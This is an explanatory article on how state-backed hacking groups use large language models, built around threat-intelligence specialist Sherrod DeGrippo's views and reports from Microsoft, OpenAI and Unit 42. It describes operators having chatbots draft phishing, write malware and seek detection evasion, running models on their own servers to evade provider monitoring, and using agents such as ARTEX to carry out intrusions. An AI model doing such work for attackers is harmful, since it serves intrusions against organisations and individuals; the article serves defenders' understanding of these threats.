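# Sherrod DeGrippo on how state-backed hacking groups use large language models

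## DeGrippo's role and the February 2024 report on five state-backed groups

Sherrod DeGrippo is a specialist in threat intelligence, which tracks who attacks computer systems, why and how, so that defenders can prepare. While at Microsoft she began to speak regularly in public about how government-backed hackers use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that can write, translate, summarise and produce computer code. Her account starts from a report that Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 14 February 2024. It disclosed that five groups working for Russia, North Korea, Iran and China had used OpenAI's models, and described what the groups had asked for. Microsoft's threat intelligence team and OpenAI's investigators did the research, not DeGrippo personally. She helped to explain it to the public and based on it her argument that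 attackers use AI only as far as they need to.

### Career

DeGrippo's interest in networks led her to security. As a girl she learned to install phone jacks so that she could have her own line, and in IT Brew's *How Microsoft's Threat Intelligence team uses AI to catch threats* (2024) she attributed her interest in network protocols to an interest in communication: "I love to talk." The earliest job listed in her biography for RVAsec, a security conference, is senior network security analyst at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons. She was later a senior security consultant at Secureworks and a senior solutions engineer at Symantec, both security companies. At Nexum she led "red team" services, in which clients pay specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it. She then became vice president of threat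 research and detection at Proofpoint, which sells email security, and ran a worldwide staff of researchers, analysts and engineers who take malicious software apart.

DeGrippo was Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy when IT Brew interviewed her in March 2024. She still introduced herself that way on 11 June 2025 in *A Peek Inside Microsoft's Global Fight Against Cyber Threats* (2025), an episode of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, which she hosted. Microsoft then promoted her to deputy chief information security officer (CISO) for its Customer Security Management Office, responsible for what the company tells its customers' security chiefs. SecurityWeek's story on the promotion, *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*, is undated. But Pandagle (2025), in *Recent Cybersecurity Appointments Highlight Leadership Shifts Across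 Enterprise and Government*, listed the promotion as recent on 15 December, so it came in the second half of 2025, probably towards the end.

Many out-of-date biographies stop there. By the spring of 2026 she was also general manager of Global Threat Intelligence, and the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast used both titles in a single episode. In August, Joseph (2026) reported in *Cyber* magazine that DeGrippo had left for Palo Alto Networks, a rival security company, to become vice president of threat intelligence in its research arm, Unit 42. CastFox's *Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* listing shows her hosting Microsoft's show as late as 3 June, and by 3 August she was co-writing announcements for Palo Alto Networks. Before that summer, she commented on LLMs as a Microsoft employee.

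### What a threat intelligence team does

At a company as large as Microsoft, the work starts with telemetry, the security data that products and services send back. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024) gave a figure of more than 65 trillion signals a day. Two years later Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said on the FBI podcast that it was over 100 trillion. Analysts search these signals for things that recur across attacks, such as a server, a web address or a false identity. When enough of them match, the analysts treat the attacks as the work of one threat actor, a person or group that carries out hostile activity against computer systems. Working out who that is is called attribution.

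Threat intelligence has to be useful to somebody. In Tanium's *How to lead a threat intelligence team*, DeGrippo advised anyone starting a team to begin with a report on the attacks aimed at their own CISO, because executives grasp a threat fastest when it concerns them. The work sometimes leads to action, as in Microsoft's operation against Storm-1152, which supplied services to several other hostile groups. DeGrippo told an interviewer for Microsoft, "We're taking them out of the game."

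Microsoft gives each established group a two-word name. The second word marks origin or motive: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea, Tempest for crime committed for money. The first word only tells one group from another. Other companies have their own names, and Microsoft's analysts write that their groups "overlap" with those of other researchers. The caution makes sense, because each company draws the edges of a group from the data it happens to hold. The five groups in the 2024 report look like this:

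| Microsoft's name | State | Overlaps with | Usual targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | APT28, Fancy Bear | Defence, transport, government, energy, NGOs and IT, including organisations connected with the war in Ukraine |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | Prominent experts on North Korea |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (probably the Revolutionary Guard) | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc | Defence, shipping, transport, health care, technology |
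| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University | Government, universities, communications, oil and gas and IT, mostly in Asia and France; opponents of China's policies |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda | US defence contractors, government agencies, makers of cryptographic technology |

### What the five groups asked for

Microsoft and OpenAI published three texts on the subject. The fullest, Microsoft's blog post *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, profiles each group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) is much shorter and describes each group in one sentence. The sixth issue of *Cyber Signals*, Microsoft's briefing for security managers, summarizes the profiles.

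Forest Blizzard is the best case to examine because it is a serious military adversary that asked ordinary questions. Microsoft ties the group to Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Its operators asked an LLM about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and certain technical parameters. They also wanted help with basic scripts, short programs that automate tasks such as handling files, selecting data, searching text for patterns and running several jobs at once. An engineering student might ask the same questions, so their significance depends on who is asking. Because the unit had spent the war attacking organisations connected with Ukraine, Microsoft's analysts said its research into satellites and radar "may pertain" to conventional military operations in that country.

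That is a reasonable guess, and the analysts presented it as one. OpenAI described the same activity as open-source research, meaning research into publicly available material. Neither company tied an answer from the model to a particular attack, satellite or radar. They had evidence of a capable intelligence unit using a chatbot to look up information and help with basic programming, and Microsoft concluded that the group was exploring the uses of a new technology.

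Emerald Sleet's requests matched its usual work much more closely. The group poses as universities and NGOs and writes to experts on North Korea, hoping that they will reply with their views on policy. Its operators used LLMs to find think tanks, government bodies and experts to approach, and to draft text that was probably for spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular person or organisation to obtain passwords, access or information. LLMs have an obvious appeal for operators who need to write convincingly in a foreign language. The operators also asked about vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. The one Microsoft names, "Follina", was already publicly known.

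Crimson Sandstorm made the most openly hostile requests. Its operators had a model write phishing emails, one pretending to be from an international development agency and another meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. They also asked for code for apps, websites and communication with remote servers, and for ways to avoid detection on a computer they had already broken into.

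Charcoal Typhoon asked for help with scripts, explanations of common security tools, and translations and messages that could win a target's trust. In 2023, Salmon Typhoon used LLMs like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, well-known individuals, US influence and other hacking groups. It also used them to translate technical papers and fix coding errors. When its operators asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused, the only refusal in the five profiles.

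The two companies' accounts differ in small but important ways. OpenAI wrote that Crimson Sandstorm was *researching* common ways for malware to avoid detection, whereas Microsoft wrote that the group was trying to get help *developing* code to do this. Microsoft also says Charcoal Typhoon sought advanced commands and deeper access of the kind an intruder wants after a break-in, which OpenAI does not mention in its sentence on the group. The companies were presumably looking at the same conversations. An outsider who hasn't seen them cannot tell which description is more accurate, so the milder one is safer to rely on.

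Microsoft's post ends with a list of nine categories of LLM misuse, which the company offered to MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Four of the nine, including crafting hostile payloads and bypassing security features, appear in none of the group profiles. The analysts explained that the list also drew on "other potential misuse of AI", so counting all nine would overstate what the five groups were reported to have done.

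Bret Arsenault, then Microsoft's chief cybersecurity adviser, wrote the introduction to *Cyber Signals*, and its featured expert is Homa Hayatyfar, a data science manager. Hayatyfar, not DeGrippo, said in the issue that AI can help attackers "bring more sophistication to their attacks". The issue also reports an influx of perfectly written phishing emails now that threat actors have AI. Microsoft gave no count and named no group for that claim, so it is much less well supported than the profiles of the five groups.

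### How the companies found the activity, and what they could not see

A rule among practitioners is to ask where the data behind any claim about threats came from. A handbook from the publisher Packt puts it more strictly, saying that nobody should trust a vendor's data or interpretations if the vendor will not disclose its sources. Its example is a vendor who announces that one malware family has infected 85% of all systems, a figure that means nothing unless one knows which systems the vendor examined. DeGrippo and her colleague Sam Rubin made a related point in Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing Unit 42 Threat Intelligence* (2026), where they described the vast amount of data the company collects each day but conceded that "scale alone is not intelligence".

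The investigation behind the February 2024 report began with groups that Microsoft already knew. Its analysts had records of the servers, addresses and accounts each group had used in earlier attacks, and they passed what they had collected from these to OpenAI. OpenAI's investigators looked for matching use of their own services, examined what those users had asked for, and closed the accounts. Neither company published the number of accounts, the number of questions, or the details that produced a match.

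This method made false accusations less likely, since nobody came under suspicion just for asking about radar. It also left large gaps, because it could not detect groups that Microsoft had never identified or known groups whose operators opened their accounts from new infrastructure.

Microsoft could also see little of what happened on other companies' models. It promised on the same day to notify any other AI provider whose services it caught a threat actor using, but it did not have access to those companies' logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes two operations, apparently from China, whose operators seemed to have used or tried to use models from OpenAI and from another American laboratory. OpenAI could examine only the activity on its own models.

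Models run privately are a worse problem because no provider logs their use or can close an account. By 2023, several developers had released LLMs that anyone could download and run on their own machines. An operator whose request was refused, as Salmon Typhoon's was, had good reason to try one.

Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors at the time, 160 of them working for states. It picked these five because they best illustrated techniques the industry should monitor, so five out of 160 is not an estimate of the share of state-backed groups using LLMs. The true share could have been far higher.

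These gaps probably skew the report toward mundane uses. Operators who signed in to a commercial chatbot from infrastructure Microsoft already knew about were either careless or saw little to hide, and such people ask for help with scripts and translations. Anyone doing something more ambitious had more reason to avoid detection. So the report is strong evidence that state-backed groups were using LLMs for everyday chores, and much weaker evidence that they were doing nothing else. Still, it includes at least one serious group. Forest Blizzard is a military intelligence unit, and if LLMs had already transformed its work by 2023, its questions might have shown some trace of that.

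### The conclusions of 2024

Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool". Neither company had yet seen a particularly novel or unique attack technique result from it, and their joint research had found no significant attack that employed "the LLMs we monitor closely". That last phrase limits the finding to the models the companies could watch, but people often leave it out when they repeat the conclusion.

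OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious work beyond what attackers could already do with public non-AI tools. Outside security experts had reached that judgement earlier, in red-team tests that OpenAI paid for of GPT-4, its leading model at the time. The five groups' behaviour was consistent with it. OpenAI's staff also wrote that they would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse.

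Both conclusions describe the models of 2023 and early 2024. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and today's leading models can go far beyond tidying up a script, completing software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Microsoft has since added a note, dated March 2026, to the top of its 2024 post, directing readers to newer research on how threat actors put AI into operation. In October 2026, Porat and Fakterman, two researchers at Unit 42, where DeGrippo now works, described an espionage campaign against government Linux systems that they call AI-powered in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (2026).

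## DeGrippo's case that attackers use AI only as far as they need to

DeGrippo argues that the attackers in the February 2024 report made modest requests because most attackers stop once they have the result they want. If a tool is good enough to get that result, they have no need to refine it further, so most will not push AI to its limits. She developed this argument over two years of interviews and podcast episodes. It fits criminals better than spies, and she partly concedes this by making an exception for the most capable groups.

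### "Just another tool"

Soon after the report came out, DeGrippo talked about state-backed hackers and AI on Safe Mode, a podcast from a security news site. The episode, CyberScoop's *Sherrod DeGrippo on APT groups experimenting with AI*, sums up the view of the time in its title. ("APT" stands for advanced persistent threat, a common label for state-backed groups.)

That April, in the Microsoft Azure Security Podcast's *Episode 95* (2024), she said that most such groups work for a government or a criminal organisation, which assigns them projects and tasks. Their job is to hit the targets they have been given that day, and she works to make them fail. Many state-backed groups are not very advanced, she said, and earn the label "advanced" by being persistent. The episode was hardly about AI, but her later argument depends on this picture of attackers as employees with tasks to finish.

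She applied it to AI on 28 August 2024, in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors*. Her guest Anna Seitz, a Microsoft security researcher, went through several of the groups in the February report and said that their use of LLMs was consistent with what they had always done. DeGrippo then said of AI, "it's just another tool", and added that defenders have always had to think about how attackers use the tools available to them. A tool can still matter a great deal, and in the same conversation she said she needed ChatGPT all the time. She used it to check whether code that strangers had posted online did what they said, and had Microsoft's Copilot make her emails sound nicer. Several of the five groups had wanted similar help.

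### The argument in full

DeGrippo made her case at greatest length on 28 January 2026, in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Fact vs Hype* (2026). Her guests were Crane Hassold, a security researcher at Microsoft, and Chloé Messdaghi, who works on AI governance. DeGrippo called herself a believer in AI, said she used it every day and compared its development to a space race, but she had doubts about attackers' use of it.

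She said very few groups keep going after they break in and take what they came for. She expects attackers to treat AI the same way, and to stop improving an email once it is passable and brings in enough to justify the time and money spent on it. She does not think they will "push this technology to the edge of the possible".

Hassold offered the "Nigerian prince" scam as evidence. Nearly everyone who receives one of these emails thinks it is stupid, yet they have been going around for some 30 years, and some have barely changed since 2005, because they still make money. Brett Leatherman of the FBI gave a more recent example on the FBI podcast. He had heard from the security chief of Amazon Web Services that attackers using AI moved on when they came up against organisations with basic protections. This account is second-hand and includes no numbers, but it describes attackers who had AI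 and still preferred an easier victim.

How good an email has to be depends on who will read it. A scammer who writes to millions of people can succeed even if almost all of them dismiss the email, but Emerald Sleet may be writing to a single expert on North Korea. If she becomes suspicious, the operator loses her as a target, and she may warn her colleagues. The old scams are therefore a poor guide to how well a spy has to write. An LLM can help an operator write that well with little effort, which is probably why the groups asked for language help so early.

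A bigger difficulty is that DeGrippo's case makes much less sense once an AI agent can do the work itself. DeGrippo said that attackers take the path of least resistance, and Hassold added that AI "doesn't really do much for" people who want the most money for the least work. Both points make sense if using AI means extra work. But Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who broke into their targets autonomously with Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents that somebody else had already built and put online. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), published later the same month, describes other campaigns in which attackers gave autonomous agents standard hacking tools.

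None of these attackers needed to push AI to its limits, so DeGrippo could be entirely right about their psychology. But her argument is about how much effort attackers will make, and people can easily mistake it for a limit on the damage they will do. An attacker who settled for "good enough" in 2023 got a tidier script or a better translation, but by late 2026 the same attitude could get him an agent that carries out much of a break-in.

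DeGrippo herself has raised the possibility that attackers use AI more than they need to. In 2024 she remarked that attackers hear the same hype as everyone else, and in January 2026 she wondered whether the bosses of ransomware gangs, which hold stand-up meetings and use ticketing systems, were telling their staff to use AI. A military officer in charge of state-backed hackers could make the same demand, and hackers under such orders would use AI more than the job requires.

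### Spies and the exception for "apex predators"

DeGrippo has spent more of her time on criminals than on spies. In August 2024 she said she mostly went after Tempest groups, and she told Leatherman she was "kind of known for loving crime". Her sense of how attackers think comes largely from people who want money and have an obvious point at which to stop, which is when they get it.

A government that employs spies has no such point, because if it has read a foreign ministry's email this month, it will want to read it next month too. Leatherman described state-backed hackers as seeking espionage and a hidden foothold in critical infrastructure, and a foothold is valuable only while the intruder keeps it. By DeGrippo's own account in 2024, many of these groups get their label from their persistence. If so, "get what you get and get out", as she put it in January 2026, describes them poorly.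 The best defence of her premise is that it applies to the individual operator, who finishes the day's task and goes home. But his employer will have more tasks for him, and one of them might be to find out what AI can do.

She does allow for exceptions. She calls some groups "apex predators", rarer and more dangerous than the rest, and said she would never dismiss them. Hassold counted state actors among these and said such groups care about completing a mission regardless of time and resources. He thought AI could do more for them than for criminals, that they had the resources to build their own tools around it, and that they were the most likely to invest in it.

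This is a large exception for anyone whose subject is state-backed hacking. Hassold estimated that 90% to 95% of all threat actors are after money, but roughly half of the groups Microsoft was tracking in early 2024 worked for states. Hassold's estimate includes a huge number of petty fraudsters who would never be on Microsoft's list. A rule that describes them well may describe few of the groups a defence ministry worries about.

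But DeGrippo's exception is narrower than Hassold's. She exempts only the most capable groups, and she had already said that many state-backed groups are not especially capable. On her account, an ordinary espionage team would behave much like a criminal gang and settle for whatever works. Greg Schloemer, who studies North Korean groups for Microsoft, gave a different reason for doubting Hassold. He told DeGrippo in March, in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), that bureaucratic intelligence groups probably lack the freedom to start playing with AI straight away. Hassold and Schloemer may both be right, since a large intelligence service could start using AI later than a small, unsupervised team and then spend far more on it. Both men were reasoning from what they know of such organisations and offered no measurements.

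The best evidence that her argument applies even to the top groups is still Forest Blizzard, the Russian military unit that asked a chatbot for help with ordinary scripts in 2023. Leatherman said that skilled state-backed hackers prefer to get in by simple means to avoid using up their more sophisticated tools, which would explain the unit's requests. DeGrippo could fairly cite this as support, since it means that even the best groups do no more than they must. But it is also a reason to worry about relying on what investigators catch, because a group that saves its best tools for the targets that need them will look less capable in its routine operations than it is.

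### Possible uses and observed uses

Hassold complained in January that conference talks and news stories confuse how attackers could use AI with how they do use it. He said that, based on what Microsoft could see and measure, there was not much AI in the attack itself. He thought it more realistic that attackers would use AI beforehand, to research targets, and afterwards, to sort through what they had stolen. DeGrippo said of using AI to research targets, "You'd be a fool not to."

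The distinction is good but hard to apply consistently. Defenders see the middle of an attack best, because it happens on their customers' computers, while attackers do much of their research and sorting on their own machines. So Hassold and DeGrippo were most confident about the uses they were least able to observe, and DeGrippo's remark is itself an argument about what attackers could do. That argument is sensible, and the February 2024 report supports the part about research on targets.

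AI use is difficult to recognise even in the middle of an attack. Hassold pointed out that people have been writing good phishing emails for decades, so a well-written one could come from a person or an LLM. The episode also includes an argument that the difference hardly matters, because an LLM improves the body of a phishing email but does not change the servers that host the fake website or the malware, and defenders can still detect those. The transcript attributes this argument to DeGrippo, although most of it seems to be Hassold's. The speaker offers to let Messdaghi come in before he goes "off the rails", and Hassold answers the teasing that follows.

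The argument works for emails that carry a link or an attachment, but Emerald Sleet often wants only a reply. There may then be no malware or fake website to find, so the text of the email is the whole attack. Messdaghi also said that people are 4.5 times more likely to click when AI has written the message. She gave no source, but if the figure is even roughly right, the wording matters for ordinary phishing too.

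Hassold was on weaker ground when he dismissed the idea of attackers using LLMs to produce a stream of "zero days", attacks on flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. He said models learn from what already exists and are not creative, as anyone who has asked ChatGPT for funny fantasy football team names knows. DeGrippo agreed. Their reasoning was outdated within about three months. CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* recounts that in April the AI company Anthropic brought Palo Alto Networks and other technology companies together to find and fix security flaws with its Mythos model. Unit 42 estimated then that attackers would have the same capabilities within a year.

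In January DeGrippo also half-jokingly asked criminals to "release some more chat logs, please." Records of what attackers type are the evidence this debate needs, and some have since appeared. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed logs that Cisco's Talos researchers had collected from attackers' own computers, where the attackers were running AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Such logs show real requests, including some that a provider might never have connected with a known group, but they come only from attackers whose machines the researchers managed to see.

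### Where DeGrippo thinks AI helps attackers

DeGrippo accepts that AI helps attackers. In January she described its use for language as the next step after spell check and grammar check, making an attacker's work a little faster and easier. She was more definite about code, telling Leatherman that Microsoft did see threat actors using AI to create code and to work better, faster and at a larger scale.

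She was more tentative about vulnerabilities. When a company announces a flaw in its software, defenders hurry to install the repair while attackers hurry to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. DeGrippo suggested that attackers could automate much of their side of this race and thought some had probably already begun, though this was her inference and she named no group that had done it. The suggestion fits a little awkwardly with her view that attackers avoid unnecessary work, because somebody has to set such a system up. But once it runs, it saves a lot of work, and attackers who depend on getting in before the repair need the speed.

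Her most interesting example concerns thefts that have already happened. She asked Leatherman to imagine that she had stolen 20 terabytes of email and client files from a communications organisation some years ago. That is far more than anyone could read. If all of it were email, averaging 100 kilobytes a message with attachments, it would come to 200 million messages. Someone who glanced at one every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 280 working years, and a team of a hundred would need nearly three.

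A thief could always search stolen data for words, or for patterns such as the layout of a credit card number, but that works only when he knows what the text will look like. A search for "password" returns every automatic reminder to change one but misses the colleague who wrote "same login as last year, just add a 7", and a search for "merger" misses the lawyers who use only a code name for the deal. DeGrippo points out that an LLM can search by meaning, so the thief can ask for every message in which people discuss login details, or mergers and acquisitions, and read only those. The model will miss some messages and return others by mistake, but he can check what it returns against the originals.

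Some of the data from an old theft loses its value, since many of the passwords will have stopped working and the mergers will be public. Other information stays useful much longer, such as who trusts whom, who is in debt, or how a particular official writes to friends. Criminals have limited use for most of that, but an intelligence service may want it for decades and has good reason to keep what it steals. DeGrippo did not present the example as one about spies, but it probably matters most for them. The example was hypothetical, but Leatherman had noted earlier in the same episode that Microsoft reported that month that threat actors were using AI to summarise stolen data.

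### "Accelerated"

DeGrippo likes to say that the "A" in AI stands for "Accelerated". She used the line on the FBI podcast when discussing the growing workload of security staff at every organisation, and later applied the same idea to attackers. On this view, AI helps people do the same things faster. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research published around the Black Hat security conference that August, which similarly found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the familiar methods.

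"Acceleration" doesn't fully describe DeGrippo's own example. For the thief with 20 terabytes of email, AI cuts the job from 280 years to a few days or weeks. Nobody would have started a job that took 280 years, so AI makes possible something he would otherwise never have done.

The FBI (2026) released the episode on 25 March, eight weeks after DeGrippo had said that attackers would not push AI to its limits. She sounded more urgent in it, telling security staff that they could make fun of the hype all they liked, but "It's here. And it does things." This may be partly because, two weeks earlier, she had hosted Schloemer and a colleague, who told her how fast some North Korean groups were taking up AI. Still, most of the difference looks like emphasis. In January she was already calling AI a transformational technology, and in March she still worried that people were getting ahead of themselves.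 The January episode was about hype, whereas the FBI wanted to persuade organisations to act. The view that attackers are lazy is also compatible with the view that AI lets lazy people do more.

By late summer her assessment of the facts had changed as well. She said goodbye to listeners of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in *A Farewell from Sherrod* (2026) on 29 July, and a month later she spoke to reporters in her new post at Unit 42. According to CyberScoop, she said AI "has seeped into every part of what threat actors do", including malware development, social engineering and even ransom negotiations. She said fully agentic attacks, in which AI would carry out every stage with little human direction, were not far off, but for now attackers were using AI "piece by piece by piece". This is hard to reconcile with Hassold's claim that there was little AI in the attack itself, which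 she had left unchallenged in January.

Her colleague Sam Rubin told the same briefing that an attacker had used an agentic framework against one of Unit 42's customers and exploited 50 applications, along with other weaknesses, in less than ten hours, which he estimated would once have taken at least ten days. He and DeGrippo had reported a much smaller change for attacks in general in an announcement for Palo Alto Networks earlier that month, writing that they had become four times faster in a year. Both figures come from a company that sells protection against fast attacks, and Rubin's is from a single case that his team was still investigating. DeGrippo's remarks at the briefing were about threat actors of every kind, but she said specifically of state-backed groups that they were learning more about the weak points in companies' systems.

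## The case that AI has already changed state-backed hacking

On 11 March 2026, six weeks after arguing that attackers stop at "good enough", DeGrippo interviewed two Microsoft analysts who thought AI was already changing how North Korea's hackers work. Greg Schloemer and a colleague whom the show calls only "Vlad H" told her on the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that one North Korean group was using AI in every step of its work. She asked whether anyone was attacking real victims with malware that AI had written from beginning to end, and Vlad said, "One hundred percent, yeah." Schloemer expected North Korea's weaker groups to start catching up with its stronger ones. DeGrippo mostly agreed with her guests' claims.

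### Coral Sleet's faster experiments

Vlad was talking about Coral Sleet, which Microsoft used to call Storm-1877. (Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number as a temporary label for a group its analysts are still trying to understand.) The group is opportunistic and wants money. Vlad had tracked it for about three years, and for most of that time its skills and targets hardly changed. Then, in the six months before the episode, it sped up, which Vlad attributed to AI. It would start a new kind of attack, try it on real victims, and then drop it if it failed or expand it if it worked.

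More staff or a better boss could also make a group faster, so direct traces of AI use matter. Microsoft had described some in *AI as tradecraft*, the study behind the episode, published on 6 March. Coral Sleet used AI coding tools to write and rewrite parts of its malware, and agentic AI to build fake company websites, set up servers and test what it had made. In samples of OtterCookie, one of the group's malware families, the analysts found green ticks and red crosses marking success and failure, and a comment that read, "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Chatbots often write scripts in this style.

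Vlad made a stronger claim on the podcast than Microsoft had made in writing five days earlier. The study describes AI as speeding up malware development that people guide, with "end-to-end authoring remaining operator-driven". Both accounts can be true if the model writes every line while a person decides what the program should do, tests it and asks for changes. In that case, "written by AI" doesn't mean nobody at Coral Sleet knows how to program. Microsoft gave no count of AI-written samples, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

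The study also found early experiments with agentic AI but no large-scale use, which it attributed to unreliability and the risk to the attacker's own operation. Most of the misuse it found involved producing text, code or media, while people chose the targets and decided whether to attack.

### Jasper Sleet and the ordinary request

Jasper Sleet is Microsoft's name for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They earn wages and gain access to their employers' systems. Schloemer estimated that there are thousands of them and said they work in loosely organised cells that each choose their own tools.

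AI helps them at every stage of employment. They have asked models for lists of names from a particular country and matching email addresses. They use models to pick out the skills required in job advertisements and write CVs that list those skills. They have used the Faceswap application to put their own faces into stolen identity documents, and voice-changing software to hide their accents in interviews. Once hired, they use AI to write to colleagues, answer technical questions and produce enough code to keep the job.

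Very little of this activity looks malicious from the requests alone. A North Korean operative's request for a cover letter reads the same as one from a laid-off programmer in Ohio, because the deception is about who is asking. Schloemer pointed out that the workers have no safeguards to get around, since they are using the models as their makers intended. A provider could look for accounts that write CVs for dozens of different people, but recruiters and careers advisers do that too, so it usually needs evidence from outside the conversation to identify the operatives, such as an address already linked to the scheme.

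Schloemer said that the need to invent believable people used to limit the scheme and that AI "completely removes that as a bottleneck." He is probably right about the paperwork. But somebody still has to get through the interview and do the work, and the scheme often needs a person in the United States to host the company's laptop so that the worker appears to be there. Once CVs are easy to produce, these requirements become the limits. Microsoft has disrupted thousands of accounts connected with the fraud. That gives some idea of the fraud's size, but not of how much AI has added to it.

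The workers also took shortcuts, which fits DeGrippo's argument. Microsoft found the same AI-generated headshot, with small changes, on CVs for different people, even though the workers had a tool that could have made a new face for each applicant.

### What AI-written code does to attribution

Vlad remembered a colleague who could name the group behind a piece of malware from how its imports (the outside code a program calls on) were arranged. Programmers have habits, such as always listing things in the same order or copying the same clumsy error message from project to project. If analysts have found a habit in several attacks that they tied to a group by other means, and it turns up in a new attack, they have a suspect before they know anything about the servers.

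This works only if different authors write differently and each author's style stays much the same from month to month. Neither condition holds when a model writes the code. Unrelated people who use the same model, whether they are hacking groups or students doing homework, get code with the model's habits. A single group can also have its malware rewritten in a new style whenever it likes, and Vlad imagined this happening three times a week. The similarity between two code samples therefore no longer shows whether they share an author. DeGrippo called this "an anonymizing function for code." Vlad expected the same trouble with web addresses and servers once agents choose them at random.

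The ticks and chatty comments in OtterCookie suggest that a model helped write it, but they don't show who used the model, and an attacker who reads Microsoft's study can have them removed.

Still, Microsoft attributed those samples to Coral Sleet. Analysts also look at whom a group attacks, which accounts it reuses and where the money goes, and people still make most of those choices. Commercial models create new evidence, because the provider has a record of the account and everything its user asked for. OpenAI used such records to find the five groups in the February 2024 report. Attribution suffers most when a group runs its own model, because investigators then lose the stylistic clues and have no provider records to replace them. Losing those clues also matters more with states than with criminals, because a government might retaliate against the wrong country.

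### North Korea's groups by October

In March, DeGrippo asked Schloemer whether North Korean activity had materially changed in the past two years. He said it was only the start, and that in another six months he would probably say "absolutely". Microsoft addressed the question on 29 October in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft ranked the most active groups on a four-stage scale (emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized). It judged overall adoption to be high and placed no group in the emerging stage.

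| Group | Stage | Some of what Microsoft reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jade Sleet | Operationalized | Posed as recruiters for three fake companies within a week in June |
| Coral Sleet | Operationalized | Since April, a system for planting malicious code in private software projects, "highly likely" built with AI |
| Jasper Sleet | Operationalized | CVs, interview answers and help keeping several false workers consistent |
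| Onyx Sleet | Accelerating | More than 100 phishing files with details specific to the target; an AI hacking agent |
| Pearl Sleet | Accelerating | The same AI hacking agent |
| Sapphire Sleet | Accelerating | "Likely" use of AI in a software compromise in August |
| Diamond Sleet | Accelerating | Fake telecom companies with tailored personas |
| Emerald Sleet | Expanding | "Possible" AI-generated voice and video |

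Much of this case is inferred from how fast the groups worked. Jade Sleet learned about new industries and approached people in them so quickly that Microsoft concluded the group was using AI. With Onyx Sleet, file metadata showed dozens of files created within minutes of each other. An office worker with a template and a spreadsheet can do that without AI, so the timing is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the wording varies between files in ways a template couldn't produce. Microsoft thought the use of an AI platform was highly likely, and judged that people still directed these operations.

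Jade Sleet's place at the top doesn't fit what Schloemer said in March, when he named it among the bureaucratic groups he expected to be slow. Either it moved faster than he expected or it had already started and he couldn't see it.

The ranking also bears on whether state-backed hackers behave like criminals, because it suggests that groups under pressure to earn money took up AI first. The three groups at the top all pursue money (Jade Sleet is best known for stealing cryptocurrency), while Emerald Sleet, which mainly collects intelligence, is at the bottom. DeGrippo said in March that the North Koreans' readiness to do whatever works reminded her of the crime world. The ranking is the reverse of Hassold's prediction in January that AI would do more for state actors than for criminals.

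But Emerald Sleet may be better at hiding it. In August the South Korean security company Genians reported that the group, which it calls Kimsuky, had been running LLMs on its own servers. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI to build smarter* described this as a way to evade monitoring. Genians is the only source for the finding, as cyberwarrior76 (2026) points out in *The Offline Turn*. If Genians is right, the group that Microsoft ranked last was already hosting LLMs itself, which most of the other groups are not known to do.

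### Agents that carry out the attack

Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet adopted the hacking agent ARTEX, a free tool for testing a network's defences that appeared online in July 2026. It connects to an LLM, divides an attack into steps and chooses a tool for each. In early November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using ARTEX to find credentials that organisations had left exposed, then using agents to act for them inside the compromised organisations.

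By the end of that month Microsoft had named six state-backed groups that used ARTEX, the two North Korean ones and four linked to China. The best known is Salt Typhoon. Eight months earlier, in March, Microsoft had not seen agentic AI at scale. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, reports that some attacks went from the first probe to privileged access within minutes. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) lists the European Commission and financial institutions in South Korea and India among the targets of campaigns linked to the tool. Attribution has become even harder because so many attackers now use ARTEX that finding it on a network does little to show who was there.

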